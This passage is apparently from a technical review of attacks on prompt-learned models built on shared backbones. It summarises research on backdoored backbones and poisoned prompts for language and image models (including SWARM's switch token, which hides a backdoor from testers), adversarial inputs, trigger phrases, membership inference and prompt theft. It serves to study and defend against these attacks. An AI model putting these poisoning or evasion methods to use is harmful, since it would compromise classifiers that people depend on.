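The attack was weaker on CLIP, where it succeeded on 60.41% of RESISC images after fine-tuning, though results varied widely between runs. Its highest success rate, 97.78%, comes from an easier test, in which ResNet-50 classified tissue images by whether they contained a tumour and the attack's target label was "no tumour". With only two classes, about half the images would receive that label anyway, and two of the older attacks also exceeded 97%.

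### Why it survives, and when it fails

Jin and colleagues think the backdoor survives because the backbone learns it together with the victim's task. Both then depend on the same internal features, which fine-tuning would likely preserve because the task needs them. Among the poisoned ResNet-50 models they compared, those that had learned the task better tended to keep stronger backdoors after fine-tuning (correlation 0.54).

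Learning the task isn't enough, though. One of the older attacks, Hibernated Backdoor, produced a backbone with 68% accuracy on RESISC before fine-tuning, but the trigger worked on only 12.30% of images afterwards. The choice of trigger also matters, since fine-tuning erased most of the effect when Jin and colleagues replaced their optimised pattern with random noise or regular waves. They acknowledge that their mathematical analysis doesn't explain how clean training reactivates the backdoor.

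A large amount of clean data didn't remove the backdoor. In a test on images of house numbers, the victim had about 201 times as many images as the attacker, and the trigger still worked 55.29% of the time. The particular images mattered more than the quantity. In a test on RESISC, the attack success rate fell from 99.65% to zero when the victim's data included clean, correctly labelled copies of all 919 images that the attacker had poisoned. A victim would rarely have those images except by luck.

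The attacker also has to predict what the victim's images will look like. Jin and colleagues prepared a backbone with photographs of house numbers and then had the victim tune it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Both datasets have the same ten classes, but the trigger changed the answer to the target digit in only 0.04% of cases, compared with 45.22% when the victim tuned and tested on house numbers.

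The trigger hardly worked on handwritten digits even before the models were trained on MNIST. Jin and colleagues took the models tuned on house numbers, in which the backdoor was active, and tested them on handwritten digits without further training. The trigger changed only 1.07% of answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training on MNIST erased the backdoor, which might still have worked on house numbers afterward.

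The attack worked when the attacker's and victim's datasets were more similar. When the attacker used RESISC and the victim used UC Merced, both collections of aerial photographs, the trigger made the ResNet-50 model label 87.46% of images from other classes as "parking lot".

### Would a learned prompt activate it?

Jin and colleagues tested LoRA once, on a small ResNet-18 backbone that the victim adapted to house numbers. LoRA trained only 2.54% of the parameters, but the trigger worked on 54.98% of images, close to the 54.10% average after full fine-tuning. Some of those images would have received the target label without the trigger. This single run shows that LoRA can activate the backdoor, but not how reliably it does so.

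They left prompt tuning to future work, and the persistence argument isn't enough to predict what would happen. Frozen weights preserve the backdoor, but they also preserve the effect of the attack's third stage, which trained the model not to respond to the trigger. If the backdoor activates only when those weights change, a user who trains only a prompt might never activate it.

A prompt could still activate the backdoor if the trigger affects the model's internal features, since the prompt and a new output layer might map those features to the target class. A learned prompt did activate Dormant Backdoor, the attack on CLIP by Li, Wang and colleagues. That attack hides its backdoor differently, so this result may not apply to Poison-then-Hide.

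## What can a poisoned prompt do on a clean backbone?

Someone who supplies a learned prompt can plant a backdoor in it without changing the backbone. In published tests, such prompts usually made the model assign more than 95% of triggered inputs to the attacker's chosen class and reduced accuracy only slightly on ordinary inputs. The attack can require far less data than poisoning a backbone, but it affects fewer people. Users can normally remove the backdoor by discarding the prompt and training a new one on clean data.

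### How a small file can carry a backdoor

The attacker is a prompt provider. A customer either sends labelled examples and receives a trained prompt, or downloads a prompt published for a common task. The customer can download the backbone from its original developer and compare its fingerprint with the published one. The fingerprints will match because the attacker has not changed the backbone.

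The provider trains the prompt in the usual way but adds a second loss. Let F(x; p) be the prompted model's output for input x with prompt p, y the correct label, t the attacker's target class and δ the trigger. The attacker minimises

L(p, δ) = average of ℓ(F(x; p), y) + λ · average of ℓ(F(x + δ; p), t)

Here ℓ is the error on the stated label. The first average keeps the prompt accurate on clean inputs, the second sends triggered inputs to the target class, and λ balances the two. In the simplest attacks, the trigger is fixed and the attacker trains only p. In others, the attacker trains p and δ to work together, usually with a limit on how much δ can change each pixel.

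Like a benign border, a poisoned one works only because the network is nonlinear. It changes how later layers respond to the trigger, and training can search for a border that makes the network respond to the trigger by predicting the target class.

A backdoored prompt needs few trained values. A soft prompt of 20 vectors for BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million weights, has 20 × 768 = 15,360 values and takes up about 61 KB. Opening the file wouldn't expose the backdoor, since the values in clean prompts are unreadable too.

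### Poisoned prompts for language models

The idea was first applied to text. In *PPT*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who uploads poisoned soft prompts to a public platform. OpenPrompt, a toolkit for prompt learning, already let users load prompts others had trained. The researchers added a trigger, the rare word "cf", to copies of some training texts and labelled the copies with the target class. They then trained only the 20 prompt vectors on the copies and the clean data together. The copies amounted to a tenth of the clean data.

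The tests covered three models and eight datasets, including film reviews, spam and offensive posts. In all 24 combinations, the trigger produced the target class at least 99.19% of the time. On one set of film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 90.48% with the poisoned prompt and 90.71% with a clean one.

The attack was easier to notice on T5, another language model, in tasks that compare two sentences. Accuracy at judging whether a sentence answers a question fell from 92.53% to 81.36%, which might alert a user who knew T5's usual accuracy.

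Two other attacks soon followed. *BadPrompt* (2022) targeted prompts trained on only a few examples, and *PoisonPrompt* (2023) targeted both soft prompts and prompts made of ordinary words.

### BadVisualPrompt: poisoning a border of pixels

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, applied the method to images. Their attack, BadVisualPrompt, works as follows for CIFAR-10:

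1. The customer sends labelled photographs to the provider.
2. The provider copies 5% of them, puts a small patch of black and white pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy and labels all the copies "automobile".
3. The provider trains an ordinary 30-pixel border on the original photographs and the altered copies together.
4. The customer receives the border and uses it with a genuine backbone.

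The table compares poisoned borders with clean ones on CIFAR-10. The ResNeXt backbone is the one pre-trained on Instagram images.

| Backbone | Accuracy, clean border | Accuracy, poisoned border | Attack success, clean border | Attack success, poisoned border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.99% | 54.75% | 9.33% | 99.94% |
| BiT-M | 61.91% | 62.45% | 10.56% | 100.00% |
| ResNeXt | 64.22% | 63.07% | 9.91% | 99.50% |
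| CLIP | 92.94% | 92.95% | 9.93% | 99.99% |

A customer who measured accuracy would see almost no difference. BadBone's large jump in accuracy on the same task is easier to notice.

One border can also hold several backdoors. Huang and colleagues trained borders that made the model predict a different class depending on whether the patch was at the bottom left, bottom centre or bottom right. The average attack success rate was above 95% in 11 of 12 combinations of backbone and dataset. The exception was ResNet-50 on satellite images, at 78.47%, mainly because of the class with the fewest training images.

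With ResNet-50, the trigger has to be near the prompt. In a test with a larger patch, 28 pixels wide after enlargement, the attack succeeded on 99.95% of images when the patch slightly overlapped the prompt. The success rate fell to 84.08% with a gap of 26 pixels and to 17.76% with a gap of 54. This is probably because convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 combine neighbouring pixels first, so the prompt has less influence on how the early layers process a distant patch. Triggers in the centre of the image still worked on CLIP.

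The attacker can partly overcome this by training the patch's pattern together with the border. With a patch of the same size in the centre, the attack success rate reached 61.56% on ResNet-50 and at least 92.96% on the other three backbones. However, the trained patch sent 26.60% of images to the target class on ResNet-50 even with a clean border, so some of its effect came from the patch alone.

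### BadCLIP: a trigger that also changes the text

In CoCoOp, a small network adjusts CLIP's text context to suit each image. *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can exploit this dependence on the image. The attack uses a similar network, called a context generator, which takes the image's vector as input and produces the context vectors that accompany each class name. Both of CLIP's encoders stay frozen.

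The score for class i is

cos(I(x), T(G(x), cᵢ))

where I is the image encoder, T the text encoder, G the generator and cᵢ the name of the class. The image x appears twice. A trigger added to it moves the image's vector and also changes the description of every class, although the attacker never touches the text directly.

Training has three stages:

1. The attacker collects 16 labelled images per class and chooses a target class.
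2. While the generator still has random starting values, the attacker trains only the trigger, a faint noise pattern that changes each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Bai and colleagues got worse results when they trained the trigger and the generator together from the start.
3. The attacker trains both together, using the clean loss and the backdoor loss, then supplies the generator to the victim and keeps the noise pattern.

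To test whether changing the text matters, the researchers also poisoned a context that, like CoOp's, is the same for every image. The table gives averages over 11 datasets.

| Method | Accuracy, classes seen in training | Attack success, classes seen in training | Accuracy, new classes | Attack success, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp, no attack | 80.47% | – | 71.69% | – |
| Poisoned fixed context | 76.19% | 95.31% | 62.73% | 2.21% |
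| BadCLIP | 79.55% | 99.52% | 69.86% | 99.02% |

With a fixed context, the backdoor worked on the classes the attacker trained on but almost disappeared on new ones. With the generator, it kept working on new classes too. Bai and colleagues also fed clean and triggered versions of the image separately into the two halves of the calculation. On average, the match with the target class was closest when both halves received the triggered version.

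On new breeds in a dataset of pets, BadCLIP's accuracy was 84.03%, compared with 97.69% for CoCoOp. A careful user could notice this gap, although it does not show in BadCLIP's averages.

The attack also appeared to transfer to other datasets. After training on ImageNet, the trigger succeeded on 100% of images in nine of ten other collections, including food and aircraft, and on 99.77% in the tenth. But Bai and colleagues say they kept the first class of the training set as the target in such tests, which for ImageNet is the tench, a freshwater fish. A real food classifier would not include "tench" among its classes, so these rates don't show that an attacker could make it mislabel one dish as another.

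### SWARM: a backdoor with a switch

A customer might test a prompt on suspicious inputs before trusting it. *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents SWARM, an attack that evades such tests by keeping one part of the prompt separate. It applies to visual prompt tuning, in which the learned values are tokens inside the model. The attacker runs a cloud service that trains the tokens and hosts the finished classifier. The service trains 50 ordinary tokens and one extra "switch token", which the attacker can attach or remove at any time.

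Three losses produce the two kinds of behaviour:

- The clean loss applies with the switch token removed. It trains the ordinary tokens and the trigger so that the model labels every image correctly, including images with the trigger.
- The backdoor loss applies with the switch token attached. It trains the switch token and the trigger so that triggered images go to the target class and other images keep their correct labels. The ordinary tokens don't change in this step.
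- The third loss is the distance between the model's internal features for a clean image with and without the switch token. It trains only the switch token and limits the side effects of attaching it.

The researchers tested SWARM on 17 image tasks, each with 800 training images. The backbone was a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them as tokens.

| State of the model | Ordinary images labelled correctly | Triggered images |
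|---|---|---|
| No attack | 61.48% | – |
| Switch token removed | 61.50% | 60.82% labelled correctly |
| Switch token attached | 59.95% | 97.90% assigned to the target class |

With the switch token removed, even a tester who had the exact trigger would find almost nothing wrong. On CIFAR-100, a version of the method without a separate switch token labelled only 36.64% of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 76% for the full method, because the same tokens had to meet opposite requirements. Leaving out the third loss reduced accuracy with the switch attached from 76.36% to 69.75%.

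SWARM requires the attacker to keep running the service. A customer who received the prompt as a file would have either the 50 harmless tokens or all 51, and could test them. A dishonest host could more simply detect the trigger with ordinary software and return any answer it liked. SWARM would be more useful to someone who can alter the stored prompts but not the rest of the service, such as a dishonest employee.

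### A poisoned plug-in that generates prompts

*Exposing Functional Fusion* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a prompt supplied as a program component instead of a fixed set of numbers. Its attack, VIPER, uses a small network that reads a vision transformer's intermediate results at three layers and generates eight new tokens at each. An attacker would publish it as a plug-in that improves accuracy. The plug-in has 2.3 million trained values, about twice as many as the LoRA attack in the same comparison, and adds 0.06 milliseconds to a 5.16-millisecond calculation.

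VIPER's average attack success rate across six datasets was 99.92%. A poisoned prompt with fixed tokens reached 99.90%, so generating the tokens barely improved the attack. It did raise accuracy on ordinary images from 82.81% to 87.77%, which would make the plug-in more attractive to download.

Liu and colleagues argue that the backdoor and the accuracy gain depend on the same few weights, so nobody can remove one without losing the other. Some of their evidence supports this. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, 0.27% of the plug-in's weights were enough to preserve both the attack and almost all of the gain.

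Their other evidence is weaker. The attack still worked after they removed 90% of the plug-in's weights, while a comparable LoRA backdoor failed after 60%. But 94.49% of the plug-in's weights were already almost zero, so removing the smallest 90% would have changed very little. In another test, they trained the plug-in on triggered images with random labels, and both the attack and the accuracy collapsed. But training on random labels would damage most classifiers, with or without a backdoor.

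A user can also delete the plug-in. On the 100-class ImageNet task, this would reduce accuracy from 91.44% to 86.16%, the accuracy of the unmodified backbone. A clean plug-in might recover the difference, but Liu and colleagues don't report results for one.

### Poisoning a prompt that several organisations train together

In joint training, no single provider controls the prompt. The server averages the participants' copies:

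p(shared) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

*BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when some participants are dishonest. In each round, these participants train their copies on clean and triggered images, adjust the trigger and send only their prompts to the server. They share their triggers privately and average them. The server then sends the combined prompt to everyone, including the honest participants.

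If two of ten participants are dishonest, their prompts make up only a fifth of the average. The backdoor can still survive because the honest participants' images don't contain the trigger, so their training doesn't directly counteract the backdoor. The attackers also refit the trigger to the latest shared prompt in every round.

The main tests used CLIP as the backbone and gave each participant six labelled images per class. The table shows results for CLIP's transformer version when all participants had similar data.

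| Dataset | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, with attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 82.27% | 82.26% | 97.49% |
| Caltech101 objects | 95.94% | 95.94% | 92.17% |
| Aircraft models | 42.78% | 43.29% | 85.54% |
| Textures | 74.17% | 73.05% | 67.38% |
| Pets | 93.68% | 92.97% | 63.26% |

The attack often became effective within the first 10 to 20 of 100 rounds. When participants had data from different classes, its success rate ranged from 31.94% to 99.52%, depending on the dataset and the version of CLIP. In most cases, the rate approached 100% once more than a fifth of the participants were dishonest.

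Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the same trigger works with an unpoisoned prompt. Their trigger is noise trained against CLIP itself, so it might cause some of these errors without any poisoning. The figures therefore don't show how much of the combined effect comes from the poisoned prompt.

### Medical images, audio and other backbones

*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier attack, BAPLe, on four medical models built like CLIP. MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP worked on chest X-rays, and PLIP and QuiltNet on microscope images of tissue. The attacker had 32 labelled images per class and poisoned 5% of them, so in a task with two classes only about three of the 64 images would carry the trigger.

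BAPLe trains a text context and a faint noise pattern together, then adds a patch of 24 × 24 pixels in the bottom left corner of the image. The noise is hard to see, but the patch could be visible. Khan and colleagues measured backdoor accuracy, the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. It exceeded 0.95 in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset. The other two, both with QuiltNet, were 0.905 and 0.820.

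With a poisoned prompt, accuracy on ordinary images usually stayed close to that with a clean prompt. The main exception was MedCLIP on the MIMIC X-ray collection, where accuracy fell from 0.585 to 0.472.

The researchers then moved each prompt and its trigger, without further training, to the other model for the same kind of image. Backdoors made for MedCLIP lost less than 0.1 of their backdoor accuracy on BioMedCLIP, but those made for BioMedCLIP became much weaker on MedCLIP. Between PLIP and QuiltNet, the result depended more on the dataset than on the direction of transfer. On DigestPath, a dataset of digestive system images, the backdoor transferred almost completely, but ordinary accuracy fell substantially, so a hospital that tested the prompt would have good reason to reject it.

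These tests show that a poisoned prompt can remain dangerous on a backbone it wasn't designed for. They don't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the trigger, since Khan and colleagues transferred both.

In *TrojanWave*, Hanif, Agro and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models that relate audio to text. They hid triggers in both the waveform and its frequencies, planted the backdoor through the learned prompt alone, and tested the attack on 11 audio classification benchmarks.

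### Does training a new prompt remove the backdoor?

A backdoor that exists only in the prompt disappears when the user deletes the prompt. The trigger can still affect a clean model, but for fixed triggers this effect is small. In BadVisualPrompt's main tests, triggers that worked on nearly every image with a poisoned border produced the target class in about 9% to 21% of cases with a clean border. Those figures include images that already belonged to the target class.

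The evidence from text is similar. On the six single-text tasks, models with clean prompts assigned at most 10.51% of texts from other classes to the target class when the texts contained the trigger word "cf". The rate reached 43.83% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. RoBERTa classified only 62.81% of ordinary examples correctly on that task, so many of these errors probably had nothing to do with the trigger.

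Trained triggers are harder to escape completely, because an attacker who adjusts the noise to suit the backbone may find a pattern that misleads it under many prompts. BadCLIP's training begins by adjusting the noise, before the generator has learned anything.

Khan and colleagues provide some evidence of this. Their defence, DePLe, trains a new prompt on clean images while pushing it away from the supplied one. With the old trigger, between 5% and 67% of images from other classes were still classified as the target class, depending on the model and dataset, though some of these would be ordinary mistakes. This isn't a direct test of ordinary retraining, and they don't report how the trigger affects a prompt trained without the push away from the supplied one.

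Retraining the prompt is practical for many customers. A customer who sent a provider 16 images per class already has enough data to train a prompt with CoOp, though they may lack the skills or hardware. Retraining offers no protection if the same provider does it or if the backbone also contains a backdoor.

### Reach and effort compared with backbone attacks

Poisoning a prompt can require much less data than poisoning the encoder. Bai and colleagues compared BadCLIP with BadEncoder, an attack that changes the weights of CLIP's image encoder. Both attacks used 16 labelled images for each of STL-10's ten classes, but BadEncoder also needed unlabelled images.

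| Attack | Extra images | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 50,000 from STL-10 | 94.83% | 99.96% |
| BadEncoder | 5,000 from STL-10 | 94.74% | 92.47% |
| BadEncoder | 1,000 from STL-10 | 94.01% | 17.39% |
| BadEncoder | 5,000 house numbers | 91.33% | 11.45% |
| BadCLIP | None | 95.13% | 98.57% |

BadEncoder needed thousands of images similar to the victim's, while BadCLIP needed 160. BadBone also used more data than BadCLIP, including half of the CIFAR-10 training set and photographs from ImageNet.

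Poisoning a prompt doesn't always take less data or computing time than poisoning a backbone. The task-agnostic backbone attacks that Wei and colleagues tested also needed little of either. Du and colleagues trained their poisoned prompts on nearly all the available training data for each task, more than 94,000 examples in one case. BadCLIP and BAPLe needed little data partly because they poison a prompt, but also because CLIP-like models can learn a new task from few examples.

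A prompt provider also has the advantage of knowing the victim. The customer hands over the data and the list of classes, and the provider can choose the label mapping. BadBone's attacker has to anticipate all three.

A poisoned prompt endangers only its users, whereas one poisoned copy of a backbone can expose unrelated users, and the backdoor can remain after they replace their prompts. An attacker who poisons a prompt also needs customers who accept prompts from others, and IBM no longer trains soft prompts for its customers. Poisoned prompts are therefore best suited to an attacker with a specific victim, or to a dishonest participant in joint training, whose prompt reaches every other member of the group.

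## Which attacks work when nothing has been poisoned?

An attacker can exploit a prompted model even if nobody has tampered with its backbone or prompt. Sharing a public backbone makes misleading inputs much easier to prepare, because anyone can download a copy and use it to find small input changes that mislead products built on the same model. An attacker can also learn facts about the training data from a learned prompt, though models adapted by other methods leak training data too.

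### Preparing misleading inputs on a private copy

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change that makes a model give a wrong answer. The attacker searches for a weakness the model already has, so the change, unlike a backdoor's trigger, works without anyone having trained the model to respond to it.

The search is much easier with a copy of the model, because the attacker can use backpropagation to calculate how each pixel affects the output and which way to change it. Without a copy, the attacker has to send trial images to the product and observe its outputs. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods can need 1,000 to 100,000 queries, which the product's owner could notice or limit.

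A company can keep its learned prompt secret, but if it uses a public backbone, the attacker already has almost the whole model. Arakelyan and colleagues tested an attack that uses only the backbone. It looks for a changed image x̃ that maximises

L(x̃) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(x̃))

Here f(x) is the feature vector the backbone calculates for the original image x. The attacker repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that increases L, keeping each pixel within a small distance of its original value. The attacker doesn't need to know the product's classes, because any classifier that relies on the backbone will receive misleading features for the image.

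The researchers trained 352 classifiers on public backbones and tested attacks across about 20,000 pairings of an attacker's model with a victim's. When the victim had trained only new output layers, attacks worked almost as well as if the attacker had the victim's full model. Full fine-tuning substantially weakened attacks prepared on other fine-tuned models, but an attack prepared using only the public backbone remained effective. Knowing the backbone's weights helped an attacker at least as much as knowing the victim's dataset and training method but not the weights.

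The backbone-only attack also reportedly beat a strong query-based method, but the comparison favored the backbone-only attack because the query-based method got only ten queries per image. The reported success rate also counts every wrong answer, including mistakes the classifier would have made on the original image.

### How much accuracy do attacked models lose?

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, report accuracy with and without an attack, so ordinary mistakes are not counted as attack successes. They tested eleven public encoders pre-trained on ImageNet, each with a new classifier on top. The attacker had CIFAR-10 images and could change each colour value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Average accuracy on road signs fell from 70.10% to 14.22%, although the attacker had no road-sign images. On animal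 photographs, it fell from 65.99% to 42.95%.

An attacker can also choose the wrong answer without knowing the victim's task. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, did this with a "threat image", an ordinary picture of whatever the attacker wants the model to see. They trained a small network to generate faint noise for each image, minimising

L = 2·‖f(x̃) − f(x_t)‖ + ‖x̃ − x‖

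where x_t is the threat image. The first term makes the altered image's features match those of the threat image, and the second keeps the alteration small. If the threat image shows a dog, a classifier that sorts animals should label the altered image "dog". A classifier with other classes should give it whatever label it gives the dog picture.

When the attacker used CIFAR-10 images, the attack produced the intended label for an average of 93.35% of STL-10 images and 60.83% of animal photographs. Results on the animal photographs ranged from 21.20% to 98.25%, depending on how the encoder was pre-trained. When the attacker used animal photographs instead, the average was above 95% on all three datasets. On CLIP, success rates ranged from 67.67% to 100%.

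Fine-tuning the encoder along with the classifier gave little protection, and the attack still succeeded on 70.65% to 100% of STL-10 images. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the encoders changing little during fine-tuning. The main tests used small ResNet-18 encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, so the results are weaker evidence about large backbones.

*SW-ProxyCE* (2026) examines public encoders for EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. It attacks private models built on these encoders without querying the models, and it describes the weakness as a shared upstream risk.

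### Would the attacks work on prompted models?

The victims in these image experiments trained classifiers on top of the backbone rather than prompts. A learned border changes the image before the backbone processes it, so noise prepared without the border may have a different effect. The attacker could train a stand-in border, as the attacker does in BadBone, and search for noise that works with it. The results make attacks on prompted models plausible but don't show how often such attacks would succeed.

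Switching to another backbone may not stop an attack. In Lei and colleagues' targeted attack, noise prepared on an encoder trained with SimCLR worked on 99.77% of images when used against an encoder trained with SupCon, but on only 19.59% against one trained with VibCreg. All three encoders had the same architecture and pre-training data. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that a shared network design mattered more for one attack, while shared pre-training and training data mattered more for another. It also warns that a low success rate may only mean that the attacker prepared the input on an unsuitable model. Resisting one such attack therefore doesn't show that a product is robust.

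Attackers can find adversarial inputs without a shared backbone, either by querying the target model or by working on a similar one. A public backbone removes most of the need for queries and lets attackers reuse their work against other products.

### Trigger phrases from plain text

Text models have similar weaknesses. Besides planting backdoors, Xu and colleagues searched for phrases that already misled the public RoBERTa-large model. They needed no data from the victim's task, only ordinary sentences from Wikipedia:

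1. The attacker hides a word in each sentence and inserts a random phrase of three or five tokens nearby.
2. The model predicts the hidden word, and backpropagation estimates which replacement tokens in the phrase would make the correct word less likely.
3. The attacker tries the most promising replacements, keeps the five best phrases and repeats the process with more sentences.

The search produced phrases such as "Videos Loading Replay" and "Email Cancel Send". Xu and colleagues trace them to scraps of web page code and menus left in the model's training data. Placing "Videos Loading Replay" in front of a text could make one classifier label fake news as real and another label hate speech as harmless.

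The researchers used the same six tasks as in their backdoor tests, with four fill-in-the-blank templates for each. The attacker could try three phrases on each text, and the attack succeeded if any of them changed a correct answer. The best set of five-token phrases succeeded 49.9% of the time on average, compared with about 18% for random words. Results varied greatly with the template. On news topics, for example, the average success rate was 43.9%, with a standard deviation of 38.3 percentage points.

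The same phrases succeeded about 41% of the time on models built on BERT-large, so the attacker may not need the victim's backbone. They worked less well when the victim used more training examples. An adapted version of the attack barely beat random words against conventional classifiers, which use a new output layer instead of filling in a blank. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the internal vectors of those classifiers much more than those of prompt-based models.

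As in the backdoor tests, all of these victims fine-tuned the whole model, so the results don't measure the risk for a soft prompt on a frozen backbone.

Out-of-place phrases are fairly easy to filter. Xu and colleagues used GPT-2 to delete words that made a text less predictable. This cut the success rate of the best phrases from 62.6% to 14.4% on film reviews and from 51.1% to 17.9% on hate speech. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 2.5 percentage points for film reviews and 5 for hate speech.

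### Can adversarial training protect a prompt?

Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand altered inputs. For a prompt p, the aim is to minimise

average of max ℓ(F(x + δ; p), y)

The maximum covers every change δ within the permitted size. For each training image, the user searches for the change that causes the largest error, then adjusts the prompt to reduce that error. The search needs extra passes through the backbone, so prompt learning saves less computation.

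A fixed border can probably do little to defend a frozen backbone, because the border is the same for every image while the attacker can fit the noise to each one. The backbone's weights also remain as sensitive as before. A prompt generated for each image might do better, but the generator would give the attacker another component to exploit.

Retraining the encoder to resist attacks can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Lei and colleagues cite one earlier defence that raised accuracy on attacked images from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered it on ordinary images from 81.99% to 68.69%.

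The ZePAD defence combines two adversarially tuned public encoders with a third encoder trained on the user's data, and gives more weight to whichever is most confident. On road signs, it raised accuracy to 94.33% on ordinary images and 70.09% on attacked ones. But the user has to train and run three networks, which loses much of prompt learning's efficiency. The improvement on ordinary images also comes partly from the encoder trained on the user's data. Without it, accuracy in a test on animal photographs fell from 91.66% to 84.51%.

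### What a prompt reveals about its training data as a whole

Property inference means working out an overall fact about a training set, such as how many of the people in it are men. Membership inference means working out whether one particular record was in the set. A prompt contains far fewer values than a backbone, but a yes-or-no answer requires only one bit of information. Training fits every value in the prompt to the data, so even a small file has ample room for this kind of information.

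Wu, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning*, tested both attacks on the 30-pixel border with 69,840 values. Their attacker is a customer who receives a border from a prompt provider and wants to learn about the provider's private images. To infer the share of men in a set of face photographs, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. They collect similar photographs and download the same backbone.
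2. They train many borders of their own, called shadow prompts, on sets in which either 30% or 70% of the people are men.
3. They treat each border as a picture and train an image classifier to distinguish the two groups.
4. They give the provider's border to this classifier.

In the main tests, the researchers trained 2,000 shadow prompts and tried the classifier on 400 others. The table shows results with a ResNet-18 backbone.

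| Fact inferred | Dataset | Possible answers | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | CIFAR-10 | 500 or 2,000 | 100% | 50% |
| Number of training images | CIFAR-10 | Six sizes from 500 to 2,000 | 95.40% | 17% |
| Share of men | CelebA faces | 30% or 70% | 99.75% | 50% |
| Share of men | CelebA faces | Five shares from 10% to 90% | 90.25% | 20% |
| Share of men | UTKFace faces | 30% or 70% | 80.50% | 50% |

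The number of images may be easy to infer partly because a larger set produces more updates in each pass through the data. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attack remained accurate when the shadow prompts were trained for more or fewer passes than the provider's prompt.

Reducing the number of shadow prompts from 2,000 to 400 made little difference, but the attacker needed the same backbone as the provider and similar photographs. The tests drew both sets of photographs from the same collection, which favours the attacker.

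### Was this record in the training data?

Membership in the training data can be sensitive in itself. If a provider trained a prompt on scans of patients with a disease, learning that someone's scan was used would reveal that the person was one of those patients. The attacker must already have the scan, or something very close to it, to run the test.

The attack relies on overfitting, which means that a model does better on its training examples than on new ones. The simplest version guesses "member" whenever the model classifies an image correctly. If half the tested images are members, its accuracy is

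½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

For a model that scores 90% on its training images and 50% on new ones, the attacker is right 70% of the time. More elaborate attacks also compare the model's confidence with that of a shadow prompt whose training data the attacker knows.

Wu and colleagues trained each target prompt on 2,000 images for 1,000 passes. On AFAD, a collection of Asian faces, their best attack determined with 93.20% accuracy whether an image had been used to train the prompt. Overfitting and attack accuracy were strongly correlated (0.89). On CIFAR-10, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 5,000 images reduced one attack's accuracy from 86.60% to 64.00%.

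For the attacker, using the same backbone as the target mattered more than having similar images. Attacks on CIFAR-10 prompts reached about 86% accuracy even when the attacker trained the shadow prompt on faces. When the attacker used a different backbone, the effect ranged from a moderate loss of accuracy to complete failure. A public backbone therefore helps this attack, but keeping the backbone secret doesn't stop the simplest version, which needs no shadow prompt.

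### Soft prompts, LoRA and examples in the text

*Last One Standing* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found much less leakage from soft prompts for language models. The study compared soft prompts and LoRA with in-context learning, in which the user puts a few labelled examples into the text sent to the model. To give the methods similar accuracy on DBPedia, a topic classification task, it used 800 training examples for the soft prompt, 300 for LoRA and four for in-context learning.

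In one study, the attacker saw only the model's predicted words and probabilities, and guessed that a text was a "member", meaning one of the examples used to adapt the model, when the model's error on it was low. With the attacker mislabeling only 1% of non-members, the attack on GPT2-XL found 1.1% of members for the soft prompt, 1.0% for LoRA and 52.0% for in-context learning. Random guessing would find 1%. In-context learning was more vulnerable because the prompt contains so few examples that each one has a large influence on the answer.

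These results are compatible with the high accuracy on visual prompts. Wu and colleagues trained for many more passes than practical use might require, used shadow prompts and reported average accuracy, whereas Wen and colleagues used a simple threshold and a stricter measure.

A stronger attack does detect some leakage from soft prompts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, used eight shadow models to attack prompts for RoBERTa-base. On film reviews, the attack scored a random review from the prompt's training data as more likely to be in that data than a random review from outside it in 56.1% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing.

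Fine-tuned models also leak information about their training data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the public model it came from, looking at the points in a text where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. If fine-tuning has still made the correct word more likely, the text was probably in the fine-tuning data. Membership inference is therefore a risk for adapted models in general, and the public model gives the attacker a useful baseline.

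### Stealing a prompt

A prompt can be worth stealing because its owner may have spent money on labelled data and training. Anyone with access to the file can copy it, and if the backbone is public, they can use it immediately. The copy is also all they need to attempt the inference attacks.

A stolen soft prompt is much less useful on another model. Wang and colleagues trained one on a two-layer compressed version of Llama2-7b and moved it unchanged to the full model. Accuracy on film reviews was 55.28%, compared with 78.67% for the full model without a prompt. Adjusting the prompt using public text and the compressed model's outputs raised accuracy to about 90%. A thief who had both the prompt and the model it was trained on could try the same procedure.

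An attacker without the file can still copy the adapted model's behaviour. In Wen and colleagues' test, the attacker sent texts to the adapted model, recorded its labels and used them to train a LoRA adapter on their own copy of the same base model. With 1,000 queries, the attacker's model gave the same label as the original on more than 80% of DBPedia texts. Texts written by GPT-3.5 worked about as well as texts from the original dataset.

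A thief whose copy agrees with the original on 80% of texts has avoided paying for labels, but may not have reproduced the original's particular mistakes, because two accurate classifiers will agree on many texts anyway. The attack worked on soft prompts, LoRA and in-context learning. A shared backbone helps because the thief only has to imitate the adaptation.

### Private training and its cost

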